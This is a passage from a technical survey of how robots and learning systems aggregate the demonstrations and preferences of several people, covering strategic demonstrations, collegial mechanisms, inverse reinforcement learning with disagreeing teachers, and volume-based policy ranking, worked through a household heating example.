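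The comparison depends on Tay having learned from the messages, and it is unclear how much it did. Fortune (2016) reported that at least part of the trouble seemed to come from Tay being designed to repeat users' statements, apparently without a filter for racist terms. A program that repeats a sentence on request has not inferred anyone's preferences, and a list of banned words might have stopped much of the offensive repetition. However, according to Popular Science's *Here's How We Prevent The Next Racist Chatbot*, Tay generated some of the worst tweets itself.

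Even if Tay did learn from its users, the episode only partly matches Gibbard's theorem, which is about what one person can gain by acting alone. Microsoft blamed a coordinated effort by a group of users. Those users may not have misrepresented their preferences either, since they apparently wanted a racist chatbot and behaved accordingly. Tay is good evidence that some people will try to steer a public learning system once they know they can, but much weaker evidence for the algebra's prediction that people will exaggerate their wishes to shift an average.

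## Demonstrations that are costly to fake, 2020

If Ben runs the heating for 12 hours to pull an average towards the 6 he wants, he has to live in an overheated house. A voter who misreports his favourite suffers no such discomfort. Fickinger and colleagues used this difference to get around Gibbard's theorem. They call a mechanism collegial when people get enough reward from their own demonstrations that they don't benefit from misrepresenting their preferences.

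In the December 2020 paper, person i picks the demonstration τᵢ that maximises

β·Rᵢ(τᵢ) + E[Rᵢ(τ_robot)],

where τ_robot is what the robot does afterwards and β is the weight she puts on her own demonstration. (This β is unrelated to the one that measured how reliably a noisily rational person chooses.) It expresses the same trade-off as α in the July paper, with β = α/(1 − α), so at β = 1 the demonstration and the robot's later behaviour count equally. At β = 0 a demonstration is a pure ballot and Gibbard's theorem applies in full. Economists had studied systems that detect a lie only when it strays too far from the truth, and Fickinger and colleagues describe their model as a softer version of this.

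### How large the weight must be

Suppose every reward is a whole number between 0 and M. Fickinger and colleagues state that if β is greater than M, every mechanism is straightforward. They give no proof, but presumably the reasoning is that a demonstration other than the person's best loses her at least 1 in reward, which counts as at least β, while misleading the robot can gain her at most M. When β exceeds M, she would lose more than she could gain.

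For rewards that are not whole numbers, the paper replaces the 1 with γ, so the condition becomes β > M/γ. Here γ is the smallest gap between anyone's highest reward and her next highest. In the household of Ana, Ben and Cleo, no setting is worth more than 0.6 to anyone, and the smallest gap is Cleo's, between medium at 0.5 and cool at 0.4. Honesty is therefore guaranteed when β exceeds 0.6/0.1 = 6. At β = 6, six sevenths of the weight falls on each person's own demonstration.

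This reasoning is sound for a vote, where everyone acts once, but it fails on longer tasks because the paper defines M as a limit on the reward for a single step, and the robot takes many steps. Suppose Cleo lives with four other people and values an evening of medium heating at 2, cool at 1 and warm at 0, so M = 2. Everyone demonstrates for ten evenings. The robot then runs the heating for ten evenings at the setting that was most popular on the last evening of demonstrations. On that evening, two of the others choose cool and two choose warm. If Cleo chooses medium, the robot breaks the tie between cool and warm at random, which is worth 5 to her on average. If she chooses cool, the robot does too, which is worth 10. With β = 3, her one dishonest evening costs 3 and gains 5, so she should lie even though β is greater than M. To rule this out, β would have to exceed the most that the robot's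 whole trajectory could be worth to her, which is 20.

γ has a similar problem. If single steps are worth 1, 0.5 or 0.49, then γ is 0.5, but two routes that differ only in one of the cheaper steps differ by 0.01. Measuring both quantities over whole trajectories repairs the bound and makes it far more demanding. With 40 steps worth up to 1 each and a gap of 0.01 between the best route and the next best, β would have to exceed 4,000.

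When a person has tied favourites, the mechanism is not straightforward at any β, because no single strategy is best whatever the others do. Suppose Cleo likes medium and cool equally. She loses nothing by demonstrating either one, so her best choice depends on the other votes. If Ana and Ben are split between cool and warm, she should show cool, and if they are split between medium and warm, she should show medium. Under the July paper's more forgiving standard, a person is truthful if she demonstrates any one of her favourites. Cleo meets that standard either way, and the robot learns nothing false about her. But a long task may have many equally good routes, and a strategic person can choose the one that influences the robot most in her favour.

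### A plurality vote with a price

A β too small to guarantee honesty can still reduce how often voters gain by lying. Fickinger and colleagues measured this for a plurality vote with three voters, three options and random tie-breaks. Each voter's utilities, r₁, r₂ and r₃ from her favourite option to her least favourite, add up to 1.

A voter can affect the result only if the other two disagree. If one of them votes for her favourite, she can make it win by voting for it too. She faces a dilemma only when the other two split between her second and third choices, as Ana and Ben did when Cleo did better by demonstrating cool. An honest vote is then worth 1/3 to her, the average of her three utilities, and a vote for her second choice is worth r₂. If the vote itself brings no reward, she gains by voting for her second choice whenever r₂ is greater than 1/3.

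Misvoting can be advantageous for 1/3 of all possible utilities. The utilities can be drawn as the points of a triangle. The points at which two given options are both worth more than 1/3 form a smaller triangle with sides a third as long, and so a ninth of the area. There are three pairs of options, which gives 3/9 = 1/3 of the whole triangle.

At β = 1 she also receives the utility of the option she votes for. An honest vote is now worth r₁ + 1/3 and a misvote 2r₂, so misvoting pays only when

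2r₂ > r₁ + 1/3.

This holds for 1/9 of the triangle. The same calculation for any β gives a share of 1/(3 + 6β):

| β | Share of utilities for which misvoting can pay |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 |
| 1 | 1/9 |
| 5 | 1/33 |
| 16 | 1/99 |

Cleo, whose utilities are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, can gain from misvoting only when β is below two thirds. This threshold is far lower than the 6 that the general bound requires.

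(The July paper puts the share of utilities that are manipulable by ballot but not by demonstration at 1/9. The difference between 1/3 and 1/9 is 2/9. The figure of 1/9 is the share that remains manipulable, as the December paper has it.)

Even these shares overstate how often a voter would gain by misvoting, because the other two voters must also split in a way that makes it useful. If they vote at random, that happens two times in nine, so a voter with randomly drawn utilities gains by misvoting about 7 per cent of the time at β = 0 and about 2.5 per cent at β = 1.

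### The grid and the work account

Fickinger and colleagues used their simulated grid again to test how much weight it takes to make honesty the best strategy on a longer task. One demonstrator was always honest and the other was strategic, and the robot pooled their demonstrations as before. When β rose above 100, the strategic demonstrator did best by being honest, and the total welfare from the robot's behaviour rose significantly.

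This 100 is not comparable with the bounds above, because the solver weighs the demonstration's reward against a squared distance between feature totals rather than against the reward from the robot's later behaviour. Missing the target by 10 on a single feature adds 100 to that distance, so the threshold depends on how the features are scaled. The test also covers only one small map.

The paper also suggests that Tay would not have gone wrong if it had read people's work accounts instead of an anonymous Twitter feed, since writing abuse from a work account has consequences. Those consequences would deter pranksters, but they would also deter an employee with a sincere but unpopular opinion. Ben's discomfort on overheated evenings is a better deterrent because it comes from the same preferences that the robot is trying to learn.

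### One person who suggests, one robot that chooses

When β is large enough, people demonstrate honestly under any mechanism, even a bad one. The robot still has to work out from these demonstrations what would be best for everyone. The July paper studies this problem with a multi-armed bandit, a standard model in which a player repeatedly picks one of several options, called arms. Her regret is the total reward she loses compared with always picking the best arm.

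*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, by Chan and colleagues, had already adapted the model to one person and one robot. In each round, the person suggests an arm and the robot decides which arm to pull. The person sees the reward, but the robot sees only her suggestions.

If the person already knows which arm is best and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can simply pull whichever arm she has suggested most often so far. Chan and colleagues proved that the expected regret then stays below a fixed limit however long the two continue. Suppose Cleo asks for medium 60 per cent of the time, cool 30 per cent and warm 10 per cent. By their formula, her total expected regret is less than 3.9. A player who learns from rewards alone can't do this well, because her regret must grow at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

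The same robot can fail badly if the person is still finding out what she likes. Someone whose first durian was unripe may never ask for another, and a robot that follows her most frequent request will then never serve her one. Chan and colleagues proved that such a person and robot can settle permanently on the wrong option. A robot avoids this if it occasionally tries every option, but less and less often, as long as the person asks most often for whatever has worked best on average so far.

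They also found that people who learn well alone are not always the easiest to help. One simple strategy is to repeat an arm that has just paid and switch at random after one that hasn't. A person who follows it alone never stops returning to bad arms. But the robot can infer from each of her suggestions whether the last pull paid, so it can do as well as if it saw the rewards itself. In simulations with four arms and 50 rounds, her average regret with the robot's help was 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. Across twelve simulated strategies, the more a person's early choices revealed about which arm was best, the lower the regret with help (correlation −0.82).

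### Honest people who reveal only their favourites

In the version with several people, the robot decides in each round whether to act or to hand control to one of them. Fickinger and colleagues are thinking of teleoperation, where several people take turns steering one machine. Each person knows exactly what every action is worth to her, and her utilities add up to 1. The robot sees which actions people choose but not what they gain. It watches for a fixed number of rounds, then commits to one action. Its regret is the social welfare it loses compared with the best action.

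The regret is zero with one perfectly reliable person, because she always chooses the best action and the robot then copies her. With several people, the regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For example, Ana and Ben never demonstrate "medium", the compromise that would serve them best, and a robot that commits to "cool" or "warm" loses 0.2 of their total utility every evening.

Committing to medium by default does not solve the problem. If medium were worth 0.1 to each of them and their favourites 0.9, Ana and Ben would still demonstrate the same settings, however long the robot watched, and choosing medium would lose 0.7 every evening.

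The theorem applies to people who never make mistakes, but mistakes would help the robot learn what they want. If Ana chooses by the noisy formula of Ramachandran and Amir with a reliability of 2, she sets the heating to medium about 34 per cent of the time when medium is worth 0.4 to her and cool 0.6, but only about 15 per cent of the time when they are worth 0.1 and 0.9. A robot that knows how reliable she is can tell these cases apart by how often she chooses medium. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (2026) finds a similar benefit in elections. When voters choose by an exponential formula of this kind, the welfare lost under plurality voting stays within a limit that does not depend on the number of candidates. A robot that could see Ana's and Ben's rewards, as the assistant of Ananthakrishnan and colleagues sees those of its one human, would do even better, because it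 would need to try each setting only once.

### Drawing out a full ranking

A robot that controls when people get their rewards can learn more than their favourites. Fickinger and colleagues designed a mechanism that gives people a reason to demonstrate their whole ranking. M now stands for the number of actions:

1. In each round, every person in turn picks an action.
2. If she has not picked it before, the robot carries it out, so she receives its reward. The action earns 1 point if this happens in the first round, 1/2 in the second, 1/3 in the third and so on. If she repeats an earlier choice, the robot does nothing and awards no points.
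3. After each round, the robot stops with probability 1 − 2^(−1/M). If it stops, it commits to an action picked completely at random.
4. If it gets through all M rounds, it commits to an action with a probability proportional to the action's points.

Each person can collect each reward only once. She prefers rewards sooner, and the process may end at any time, so she picks her favourite action first, then her second favourite, and so on.

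With three actions, the robot stops after each round with a probability of about 21 per cent. For any number of actions, the chance of getting through every round is exactly one half. (The July paper gives the stopping probability as 2^(−1/M), which would leave a robot with three actions less than a 1 per cent chance of ever using the points.)

The random half protects against disasters by giving every action some chance of being chosen, since an action that people rank low can still have the highest total utility. The standard measure for such a procedure is its distortion, the worst-case ratio of the best achievable total utility to the total the procedure achieves. According to the survey *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (2021), Procaccia and Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 to measure what a decision loses when it rests on limited information about preferences, such as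 rankings. Fickinger and colleagues state that their mechanism has a distortion of O(√(M log M)), meaning that it grows no faster than a constant times √(M log M).

Picking an action completely at random has a distortion of M, the number of actions, because there may be only one action that anyone cares about. Going from 10 to 1,000 actions multiplies the distortion of random choice by 100 and the mechanism's bound by about 17.

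Rankings are necessary for this improvement. *Best of Both Distortion Worlds* (2023) cites a result by Borodin and others on lotteries that use only each person's top t choices out of m. The best such lotteries have a distortion on the order of m/t or √m, whichever is larger. With 100 actions, using only favourites gives a distortion on the order of 100, the same order as picking at random. Using everyone's top ten reduces it to the order of 10, and longer lists cannot improve on that order.

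The guarantee means little in a small household. If Ana and Ben both reveal their full rankings, cool and warm earn 4/3 points each and medium earns 1. After mixing in the random half, the robot chooses cool and warm about 35 per cent of the time each, and medium about 30 per cent. The expected total utility is 0.66, slightly below the 0.67 from picking at random and well below the 0.8 from always choosing medium.

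The procedure as printed also has a small loophole. By the third round, the only new action left for Ana is warm, which is worth nothing to her, and picking it would give it points. She does better to repeat cool. That earns her nothing, but it keeps warm's chances down. The robot could close this loophole by awarding the remaining points itself, since it can see which action she has left out.

### What a ballot could do already

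Boutilier and colleagues had already proposed the final lottery for ordinary elections as the harmonic rule, and the mechanism's bound comes from their work. Ebadian, Kahng and colleagues (2022), in *Optimized Distortion and Proportional Fairness in Voting*, note that Bhaskar and others showed in 2018 that this rule is already immune to manipulation when people just write down their rankings. The rule amounts to drawing one voter at random and then an option from her list. With three options, she gets her favourite 44 per cent of the time, her second choice 30 per cent and her last choice 26 per cent. Moving an option up her list raises its chance and lowers another's, so she does best to list them in their true order.

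Gibbard's 1978 theorem allows such a rule because the rule is a lottery among procedures that each depend on one person. Bhaskar and others also proved that the distortion of any rule immune to manipulation grows at least as fast as √(m log m). Ebadian and colleagues found a rule whose distortion grows only as √m, the best possible for any lottery based on rankings, but people can manipulate it.

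The sequence of demonstrations therefore collects information that people would have given honestly in a written ranking, and it provides the same guarantee. It is useful when people cannot easily write one down, perhaps because they know how to do a task but would struggle to describe the alternatives. However, it takes M rounds of everyone's time, which is practical for three heating settings but not for the 10²⁴ sequences of moves on the grid.

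Both rules also depend on everyone's utilities having the same total. Ebadian and colleagues point out that without a restriction like this, every rule has a distortion at least on the order of m, so rankings are hardly better than picking at random. This is because some people may care a great deal and others not at all. If Ben barely notices the temperature, his ranking still counts as much as Ana's.

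### Where people earn enough from demonstrating

Collegial mechanisms require people to care more about their own demonstrations than about what the robot does later. Recommendation systems, one of the motivating examples in both 2020 papers, rarely meet this condition. Someone who skips a song they like loses a few minutes of music but may change their recommendations for weeks. In *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (2024), a laboratory experiment and survey, participants changed their behaviour when they believed that doing so would improve their recommendations. About 47 per cent clearly reported doing this on platforms they use, 28 per cent said they did not, and the remaining answers were ambiguous. Some people did it to help the algorithm, like the teacher in the original assistance game, while others wanted to hide information from it.

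The Pittsburgh taxi drivers are a more promising case. Ziebart and colleagues recorded them while they were earning their living, so a driver who took a detour to mislead a route planner would have lost time and money. But the drivers had this reason to be honest because they did the driving themselves, and a robot is usually meant to take over the work.

The July paper's own guarantee makes the difficulty clear. Each person demonstrates T times, and the robot counts her most frequent choice as her vote. To change that vote, she has to show something other than her favourite at least half the time. Fickinger and colleagues prove that nobody gains by this if T is greater than 2C/ε, where C is a limit on anyone's utility and ε is a lower limit on the gap between a favourite and the next best action. For Ana, Ben and Cleo, just over 12 demonstrations each would be enough. (The proof also needs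 the others not to react to what a person demonstrates. If Ben punished Ana with a warm evening each time she chose cool, honesty could cost her more than it gained.)

That figure is for a robot that acts only once afterwards. Suppose it runs the heating for a year, and Ana and Ben are split between cool and warm. By changing her vote from medium to cool, Cleo gains about 0.07 an evening for 365 evenings, but loses 0.1 on half the evenings she demonstrates. For honesty to be the better choice, she would have to demonstrate for about 487 evenings, four months longer than the robot would then run the heating.

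## Combining demonstrators' policies by voting and fairness rules, 2020 to 2026

Even when everyone demonstrates honestly, their demonstrations may differ, and the robot must then decide what to do. Suppose Ana demonstrates a cool temperature setting and Ben a warm one. They may both be trying to show what is best for the household, each with a slight error, in which case the robot should look for the setting they were both aiming at. Or Ana may prefer a cool house and Ben a warm one. Then there is no right setting to discover, and the robot needs a fair way to choose.

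### Errors around one shared reward

In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning From Like-Minded Teachers*, Noothigattu, Yan and Procaccia (2021) worked out what a robot can learn from people who disagree only by mistake. They assume one true set of reward weights, w*. Teacher i has weights wᵢ = w* + ηᵢ, where ηᵢ is a random error, and acts optimally for those weights. The robot sees one trajectory from each teacher and must find a policy that does well by w*. To motivate this model, they cite John Rawls's comparison of morality with grammar. Speakers of a language share its rules but make slips when tired or distracted, and people may share moral rules in the same way.

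The robot pools the trajectories and runs feature matching. Policies with the same feature totals earn the same return, so the resulting policy earns about as much, by the true weights, as following a randomly chosen teacher's policy. With three features and a discount factor of 0.9, no return can exceed about 17, and the theorem requires about 80,000 teachers to come within 1 of this benchmark with 95 per cent confidence. This bound is very conservative, since 50 teachers were enough to make the two returns almost equal in simulations by Noothigattu and colleagues.

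A random teacher is a reasonable benchmark if the errors are small. Let μᵢ be the feature expectations of her policy and μ* those of the policy that is best for w*. By her own weights, her policy is at least as good as the best one, so wᵢ·μᵢ ≥ wᵢ·μ*. Substituting w* + ηᵢ for wᵢ and rearranging gives

w*·μ* − w*·μᵢ ≤ ηᵢ·(μᵢ − μ*).

The left side is her loss under the true weights, and it is at most the amount her errors contribute to the comparison. With d features and normally distributed errors of standard deviation σ, the average loss grows at most in proportion to dσ. In one simulated task, the teachers crossed a room to fetch milk, soothing crying babies on the way and trying not to disturb the quiet ones. The true weights were 1, 0.5 and −0.5. A randomly chosen teacher's policy earned 3.93 on average at σ = 0.5 and only 0.39 at σ = 1.

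More teachers do not remove this loss, because an average of imperfect policies is still imperfect. Noothigattu and colleagues proved that no method can always do better. In their counterexample, one action scores moderately on two equally important features, while two other actions each score high on one feature and slightly below zero on the other. The balanced action is best, but a teacher who overrates one feature picks the action that is strong on it. They tune the scores so that exactly a third of the teachers pick each action. They then add more features so that the true weights determine which of the three actions is the balanced one, while the teachers still split into thirds. The robot therefore cannot tell which action is best, even with infinitely many teachers.

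When the pattern of choices identifies the best action, the robot may find it even if few teachers choose it. For problems with a single state, Noothigattu and colleagues search for the weights whose predicted split of choices is closest to the observed one. This requires knowing how the errors are distributed. In one test problem, with σ = 1, the best action is worth 2 and the others 2 − δ. At δ = 0.25, only about one teacher in eight picks the best action. With 500 teachers, their method found the best action every time unless δ was extremely small, whereas the most popular action was wrong until δ reached about 1. Similar reasoning could lead a robot to choose medium heating when nearly everyone demonstrates cool or warm.

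If Ana and Ben have truly different tastes, feature matching still does as well as following a random teacher, whatever the teachers' weights are, but a random teacher is no longer a good guide. A robot that matches Ana's and Ben's choices runs cool on half the evenings and warm on the other half, which serves them as badly as drawing one of their ballots at random.

The robot can't easily tell from the data whether a teacher's deviation from the average is a mistake to average away or a preference to respect. Any set of weights can be written as an average plus each person's deviation from it, and in this model teachers' errors are as stable as their preferences. Telling the two apart usually requires a judgment about the people and the task.

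### One goal, different skills

Teachers can also share a goal and differ in skill. Beliaev and Pedarsani, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators* (2024), had the robot estimate each demonstrator's expertise along with the reward. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, instead start from a declared limit εₖ on how far demonstrator k falls short of the best possible return. Their method keeps every reward function under which

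best possible return − demonstrator k's return ≤ εₖ

holds for all the demonstrators at once. Each new demonstrator can only shrink this set. Kim and colleagues proved that the set can lead to the true optimal behaviour even if no demonstrator comes close to it, provided that together they cover enough of the task.

They tested this on a 20 × 20 grid with 20 portals that carry the traveller from one square to another. In one version, each demonstrator knew only one portal and did not use the others. In another, each new demonstrator knew one more portal than the last, so the twentieth was optimal. The scores measure how far the truly best policy falls short of optimal under the learned reward, so lower is better.

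| | Kim and colleagues | Maximum entropy IRL |
|---|---|---|
| One portal each, 1 demonstrator | 0.389 | 0.564 |
| One portal each, 20 demonstrators | 0.043 | 0.550 |
| Growing knowledge, 1 demonstrator | 0.428 | 0.594 |
| Growing knowledge, 20 demonstrators | 0.002 | 0.330 |

Maximum entropy IRL tends to give high rewards to whatever the pooled demonstrators do often, and here they often ignore portals they don't know about. The new method also did better in a small test with a language model, in which each of five simulated demonstrators could use only one of five arithmetic tools. Its learned scores ranked a fully correct answer above a nearly correct one 64 per cent of the time with one demonstrator and 75 per cent with five. Maximum entropy IRL did worse than guessing, averaging 32 per cent.

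The method depends on the declared limits, which Kim and colleagues acknowledge may be unknown in practice. They suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking performance. The method also depends on the demonstrators sharing one goal. If Ana always chooses cool and Ben always chooses warm, it would look for a single reward that makes both of them nearly optimal. Among the remaining rewards, it would pick the one that most separates the demonstrators from random behaviour, which would give medium no reward.

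Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, allow demonstrators to have different goals. Their algorithm sorts unlabelled trajectories into groups, learns a separate reward for each group, and infers which places are off limits to everyone. On a 6 × 6 grid, given ten paths from someone who liked grass and ten from someone who liked rocks, it correctly inferred that both had to avoid water. It also wrongly marked some harmless squares as forbidden because neither person had gone there. The robot can learn from these groups that people want different things, but it still has to choose one policy for all of them.

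### Why the sum of inferred rewards is arbitrary

The obvious choice is to add up the inferred rewards and plan for the total. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, object that the result depends on the scale of each person's rewards, which behaviour leaves open. Tripling Ana's utilities or adding 1 to them would not change what she does alone, but it can change what the robot does for the group:

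| | Cool | Medium | Warm | Robot chooses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.6 | Medium |
| Sum, with Ana's utilities tripled | 1.8 | 1.6 | 0.6 | Cool |
| Minimum utility | 0 | 0.4 | 0 | Medium |
| Minimum, with 1 added to Ana's utilities | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 | Warm |

Treating disagreement as error does not avoid the problem. If people's errors average to zero, the true weights are the average of everyone's weights, and maximising the average is the same as maximising the sum.

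A vote needs only rankings, which stay the same when someone's utilities are multiplied by a positive number or shifted by a constant. In principle, the robot could work out how each person ranks every policy and apply the Borda count, but there can be far too many policies to rank one by one. A task with 243 states and six actions has about 10¹⁸⁹ policies, even counting only those that always take the same action in a given state.

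### Ranking policies by volume

Alamdari and colleagues replace counting with measuring. They describe a policy by the share of time d(s, a) that the robot spends in state s taking action a. These shares can't be negative and must add up to 1. They must also respect the way the world works, so for every state s

Σₐ d(s, a) = Σ_{s′,a′} T(s | s′, a′)·d(s′, a′).

Let d(s, a) be the share of time the robot spends in state s taking action a. The total share for each state must match how often the robot's actions bring it there. The lists of shares that meet this condition form a solid with flat sides, called the state-action occupancy polytope. Each point in it corresponds to a policy, which may choose actions at random. If R(s, a) is a person's reward for action a in state s, her average reward is Σ d(s, a)·R(s, a), so the policies she likes equally lie on a flat slice through the solid.

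A policy's rank for a person is the share of the polytope's volume made up of policies she likes no better than that one. This equals the chance that a policy picked uniformly at random from the polytope would be no improvement for her. Tripling all her utilities doesn't change the rank, because it doesn't change which policies she prefers to which.

The heating example has only one state, and the polytope is a triangle whose corners are always cool, always medium and always warm. For Ana, the policies worth at most v fill v²/0.24 of the triangle when v is 0.4 or less. Always medium is worth 0.4 to her, so its rank is 0.16/0.24 = 0.67.

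| Policy | Ana's utility | Ana's rank | Ben's utility | Ben's rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cool | 0.6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Always medium | 0.4 | 0.67 | 0.4 | 0.67 |
| Each setting a third of the time | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.46 |
| Cool half the time, warm half the time | 0.3 | 0.38 | 0.3 | 0.38 |
| Always warm | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |

These ranks contain more information than a ranking of the three settings. If medium were worth 0.1 to each person and each person's favourite were worth 0.9, medium's rank would fall to 0.11, below most of the mixtures of cool and warm.

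### Vetoes and guaranteed ranks

Once a policy has a rank, rules from social choice theory can be applied to it. The proportional veto core, which Hervé Moulin proposed for ordinary elections in 1981, lets any x per cent of the people veto x per cent of the alternatives. For example, a policy is outside the core if 60 per cent of the people prefer every policy in some set to it and that set fills more than 40 per cent of the volume.

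Alamdari and colleagues find a policy in the core with a procedure that Chaudhury and others developed for training shared models. Each of the n people in turn removes the policies she likes least, up to slightly less than 1/n of the original volume, and the robot chooses from what is left. If Ana goes first, she removes nearly half of the triangle, which eliminates every policy worth less than about 0.35 to her. Ben then removes nearly as much again, leaving only a small region around his favourite of the remaining policies. That policy is medium 87 per cent of the time and warm 13 per cent, and it gives Ana 0.35 and Ben 0.43. If Ben had gone first, their positions would be reversed. The policy of always choosing medium is also in the core, but this procedure doesn't find it.

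A policy is q-quantile fair if its rank is at least q for every person. Alamdari and colleagues proved that a policy with q of at least 1/e, about 0.37, exists however many people there are and however strongly they disagree. The proof uses the polytope's centroid, or centre of gravity. In 1960 Branko Grünbaum showed that any flat cut through the centroid of such a solid leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side. For each person, the policies she likes exactly as much as the centroid lie on such a cut, so at least 1/e of all policies are no better for her than the centroid.

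With ℓ combinations of state and action, the exact guarantee is ((ℓ − 1)/ℓ)^(ℓ−1), which is 4/9 for the three heating settings. No rule can promise more. If each of three people dislikes a different setting, someone must put up with hers at least a third of the time, and that person's rank is then at most 4/9. (The printed proof instead gives each person one action she likes. With three actions, everyone can then have a rank of 5/9, so that example doesn't show that the guarantee is the best possible.)

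The centroid is a poor choice in practice because it doesn't depend on what people want. In the heating example, it means using each setting a third of the time, which Ana and Ben both like less than always using medium. Alamdari and colleagues therefore search for the largest possible q, a rule called max-quantile. For a trial value of q, they calculate the return each person needs to reach that rank, then use linear programming to check whether any policy gives everyone enough. If one does, they try a larger q. For Ana and Ben, the search ends at two thirds, with the heating always set to medium.

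### Approvals and Borda points

Under approval voting, a person approves of a policy if its rank for her is at least some threshold α, and the policy with the most approvals wins. How hard it is to find the winner depends on α. If α is at most 1/e, there is always a policy that everyone approves of, and the search just described finds one. If α is 1, people approve only of policies that are optimal for them, so the rule becomes plurality voting.

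Plurality votes are easy to count with three candidates, but finding the winner is very hard when the candidates are a polytope of policies. Alamdari and colleagues show this with a network in which each person is a point and each line between two people represents a state where they want different actions. A policy can be optimal for a whole group only if no line connects any two of its members. Finding the policy with the most votes therefore means finding the largest group with no lines between its members, which is a hard problem. With n people, no fast algorithm can guarantee much more than 1/√n of the largest possible number of votes, or about 1 per cent for 10,000 people, unless every problem in NP has a fast algorithm.

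Finding the exact winner is also NP-hard for any α above 7/8. The proof uses the problem of finding how many conditions of the form "this or that is true" can hold together. Each condition becomes three people, one for each way of meeting it, and each person cares about two yes-or-no choices. A policy can be in a person's top eighth only if both choices go her way more than half the time. This can happen for at most one of the three people, so the number of approvals equals the number of conditions met. These proofs leave open how hard the problem is for thresholds between 1/e and 7/8. In practice, the group can be small enough for standard optimisation software, which needs only one yes-or-no variable per person.

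The Borda count becomes the sum of everyone's ranks. In an ordinary Borda count, the three heating settings tie. When ranks are measured by volume, the policy of always using medium wins with a score of 1.33, while always using cool and always using warm each score 1. If medium is worth only 0.1 and the favourites 0.9, the winning policy uses cool half the time and warm half the time, and scores 1.44. The rule can therefore produce different winners for two households that rank the settings identically.

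Nobody knows whether a fast algorithm for this version of Borda exists, and Alamdari and colleagues suspect that none does. They show that max-quantile is a simple approximation. Each person's rank is at most 1, so the total for n people is at most n, while a q-quantile fair policy has a total of at least qn. Max-quantile therefore always achieves at least about 37 per cent of the best possible Borda total.

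### Watching five warehouses

Alamdari and colleagues tested the rules on a simulated inspector who looks after five warehouses but can check only one at a time. Each warehouse is normal, at risk or having an incident, which makes 3⁵ = 243 states. Checking a warehouse returns it to normal. An unchecked one gets worse with a probability between 0.5 and 0.8 at each step. Each person cares about some warehouses and loses reward when one of them has an incident.

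One scenario had five people who each cared about a different warehouse, and the other had ten people who each cared about a random selection of warehouses. The results below average ten random versions of each scenario, with returns rescaled so that 0 is a person's worst possible outcome and 1 is her best. The Gini index measures inequality and is 0 when everyone does equally well. Nash welfare is the geometric mean of the returns, which is close to zero if anyone gets almost nothing.

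| Rule | Gini, five people | Nash welfare, five people | Gini, ten people | Nash welfare, ten people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian (largest sum) | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Egalitarian (largest minimum) | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Approval, α = 0.8 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Approval, α = 0.9 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
| Borda | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Max-quantile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

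With five people, Borda and max-quantile are practically tied. With ten, max-quantile gives clearly more equal outcomes, while Borda has slightly higher Nash welfare. The difference in Nash welfare is about 0.03, and the standard errors are almost as large, so it may be due to chance.

The utilitarian and egalitarian rules scored low partly because of the experiment's design. The experiment multiplied each person's losses by a random factor between 0.25 and the number of people, so with five people an incident could count twenty times as much for one person as for another. The scoring then removed these factors. This is the right test if the factors are meaningless, as they are when a robot has guessed them from behaviour. But if one person really suffered twenty times as much from an incident, the utilitarian rule would be right to send the inspector to her warehouse more often, and ranks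 don't reflect that difference. Alamdari and colleagues also left out an obvious alternative, which is to rescale everyone's returns to run from 0 to 1 and then add them up. In the heating example, that rule also chooses medium.

### What the ranks take for granted

Alamdari and colleagues assume that the robot has already recovered each person's reward accurately, except for its scale and an added constant, which don't affect the ranks. Demonstrations may not contain enough information for this. The Borda winner depends on whether medium is worth 0.4 or 0.1 to Ana, which she doesn't reveal if she always chooses cool. Noisy behaviour can reveal enough to compute volume ranks, because the noisy-choice formula leaves only the scale and the constant undetermined, but the robot may need to observe a lot of it. If Ben chooses by that formula with a reliability of 2, he sets the heating to medium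 34 per cent of the time when it is worth 0.4 to him and 28 per cent of the time when it is worth 0.25. It would take roughly 200 evenings to tell the two apart with any confidence.

They also set aside strategic behaviour. They expect a result like Gibbard's to hold for policies too, but argue that cheating would be difficult, since a person would have to behave in a way that leads the robot to infer a reward whose ranks produce a better policy for her. The heating example suggests that it can be easy. Suppose Ben values medium at 0.4 but acts as though it were worth 0.25, by choosing it on 28 per cent of evenings instead of 34. Max-quantile then uses medium 89 per cent of the time and warm 11 per cent. Ben's utility rises from 0.40 to 0.42, and Ana's falls to 0.36. Ben loses nothing while demonstrating, because he spends more evenings in the warmth he prefers. But if he acts as though medium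 were worth less than 0.2, the rule replaces it with a mixture of cool and warm, and he gets about 0.25 at most.

A rank also depends on which policies the robot compares and how it measures them. Suppose the household buys a second heater that warms the house exactly as well as the first. Nobody's preferences change, but the robot now has two ways to choose warm, so a larger share of its possible policies are warm ones. Medium's rank rises to 0.89 for Ana and falls to 0.44 for Ben. To even out their ranks, max-quantile now uses warm about 27 per cent of the time, which cuts Ana's utility from 0.40 to 0.29.

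The volume is also hard to measure on larger tasks. For the warehouses, Alamdari and colleagues sampled 500,000 random policies and fitted a smooth curve to each person's returns. Policies that inspect warehouses sensibly are probably very rare among random ones, so the ranks of the best policies may depend more on the shape of the fitted curve than on the samples. Sampling took up to two hours for each version of the task, and Alamdari and colleagues say that going beyond thousands of people, states and actions will require better algorithms.

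## From demonstrators to the annotators and users of language models, 2023 to 2026

The annotators who help train a language model compare pairs of answers and rarely give demonstrations. Developers pool the choices of many annotators to train a single reward model. This creates the same problem as Ana and Ben's heating, because annotators may disagree about what makes a good answer, but the reward model gives each answer only one score.

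### A reward model that counts votes

The usual reward model relies on the Bradley–Terry formula. If u(a) is the score of answer a, an annotator picks a over b with probability

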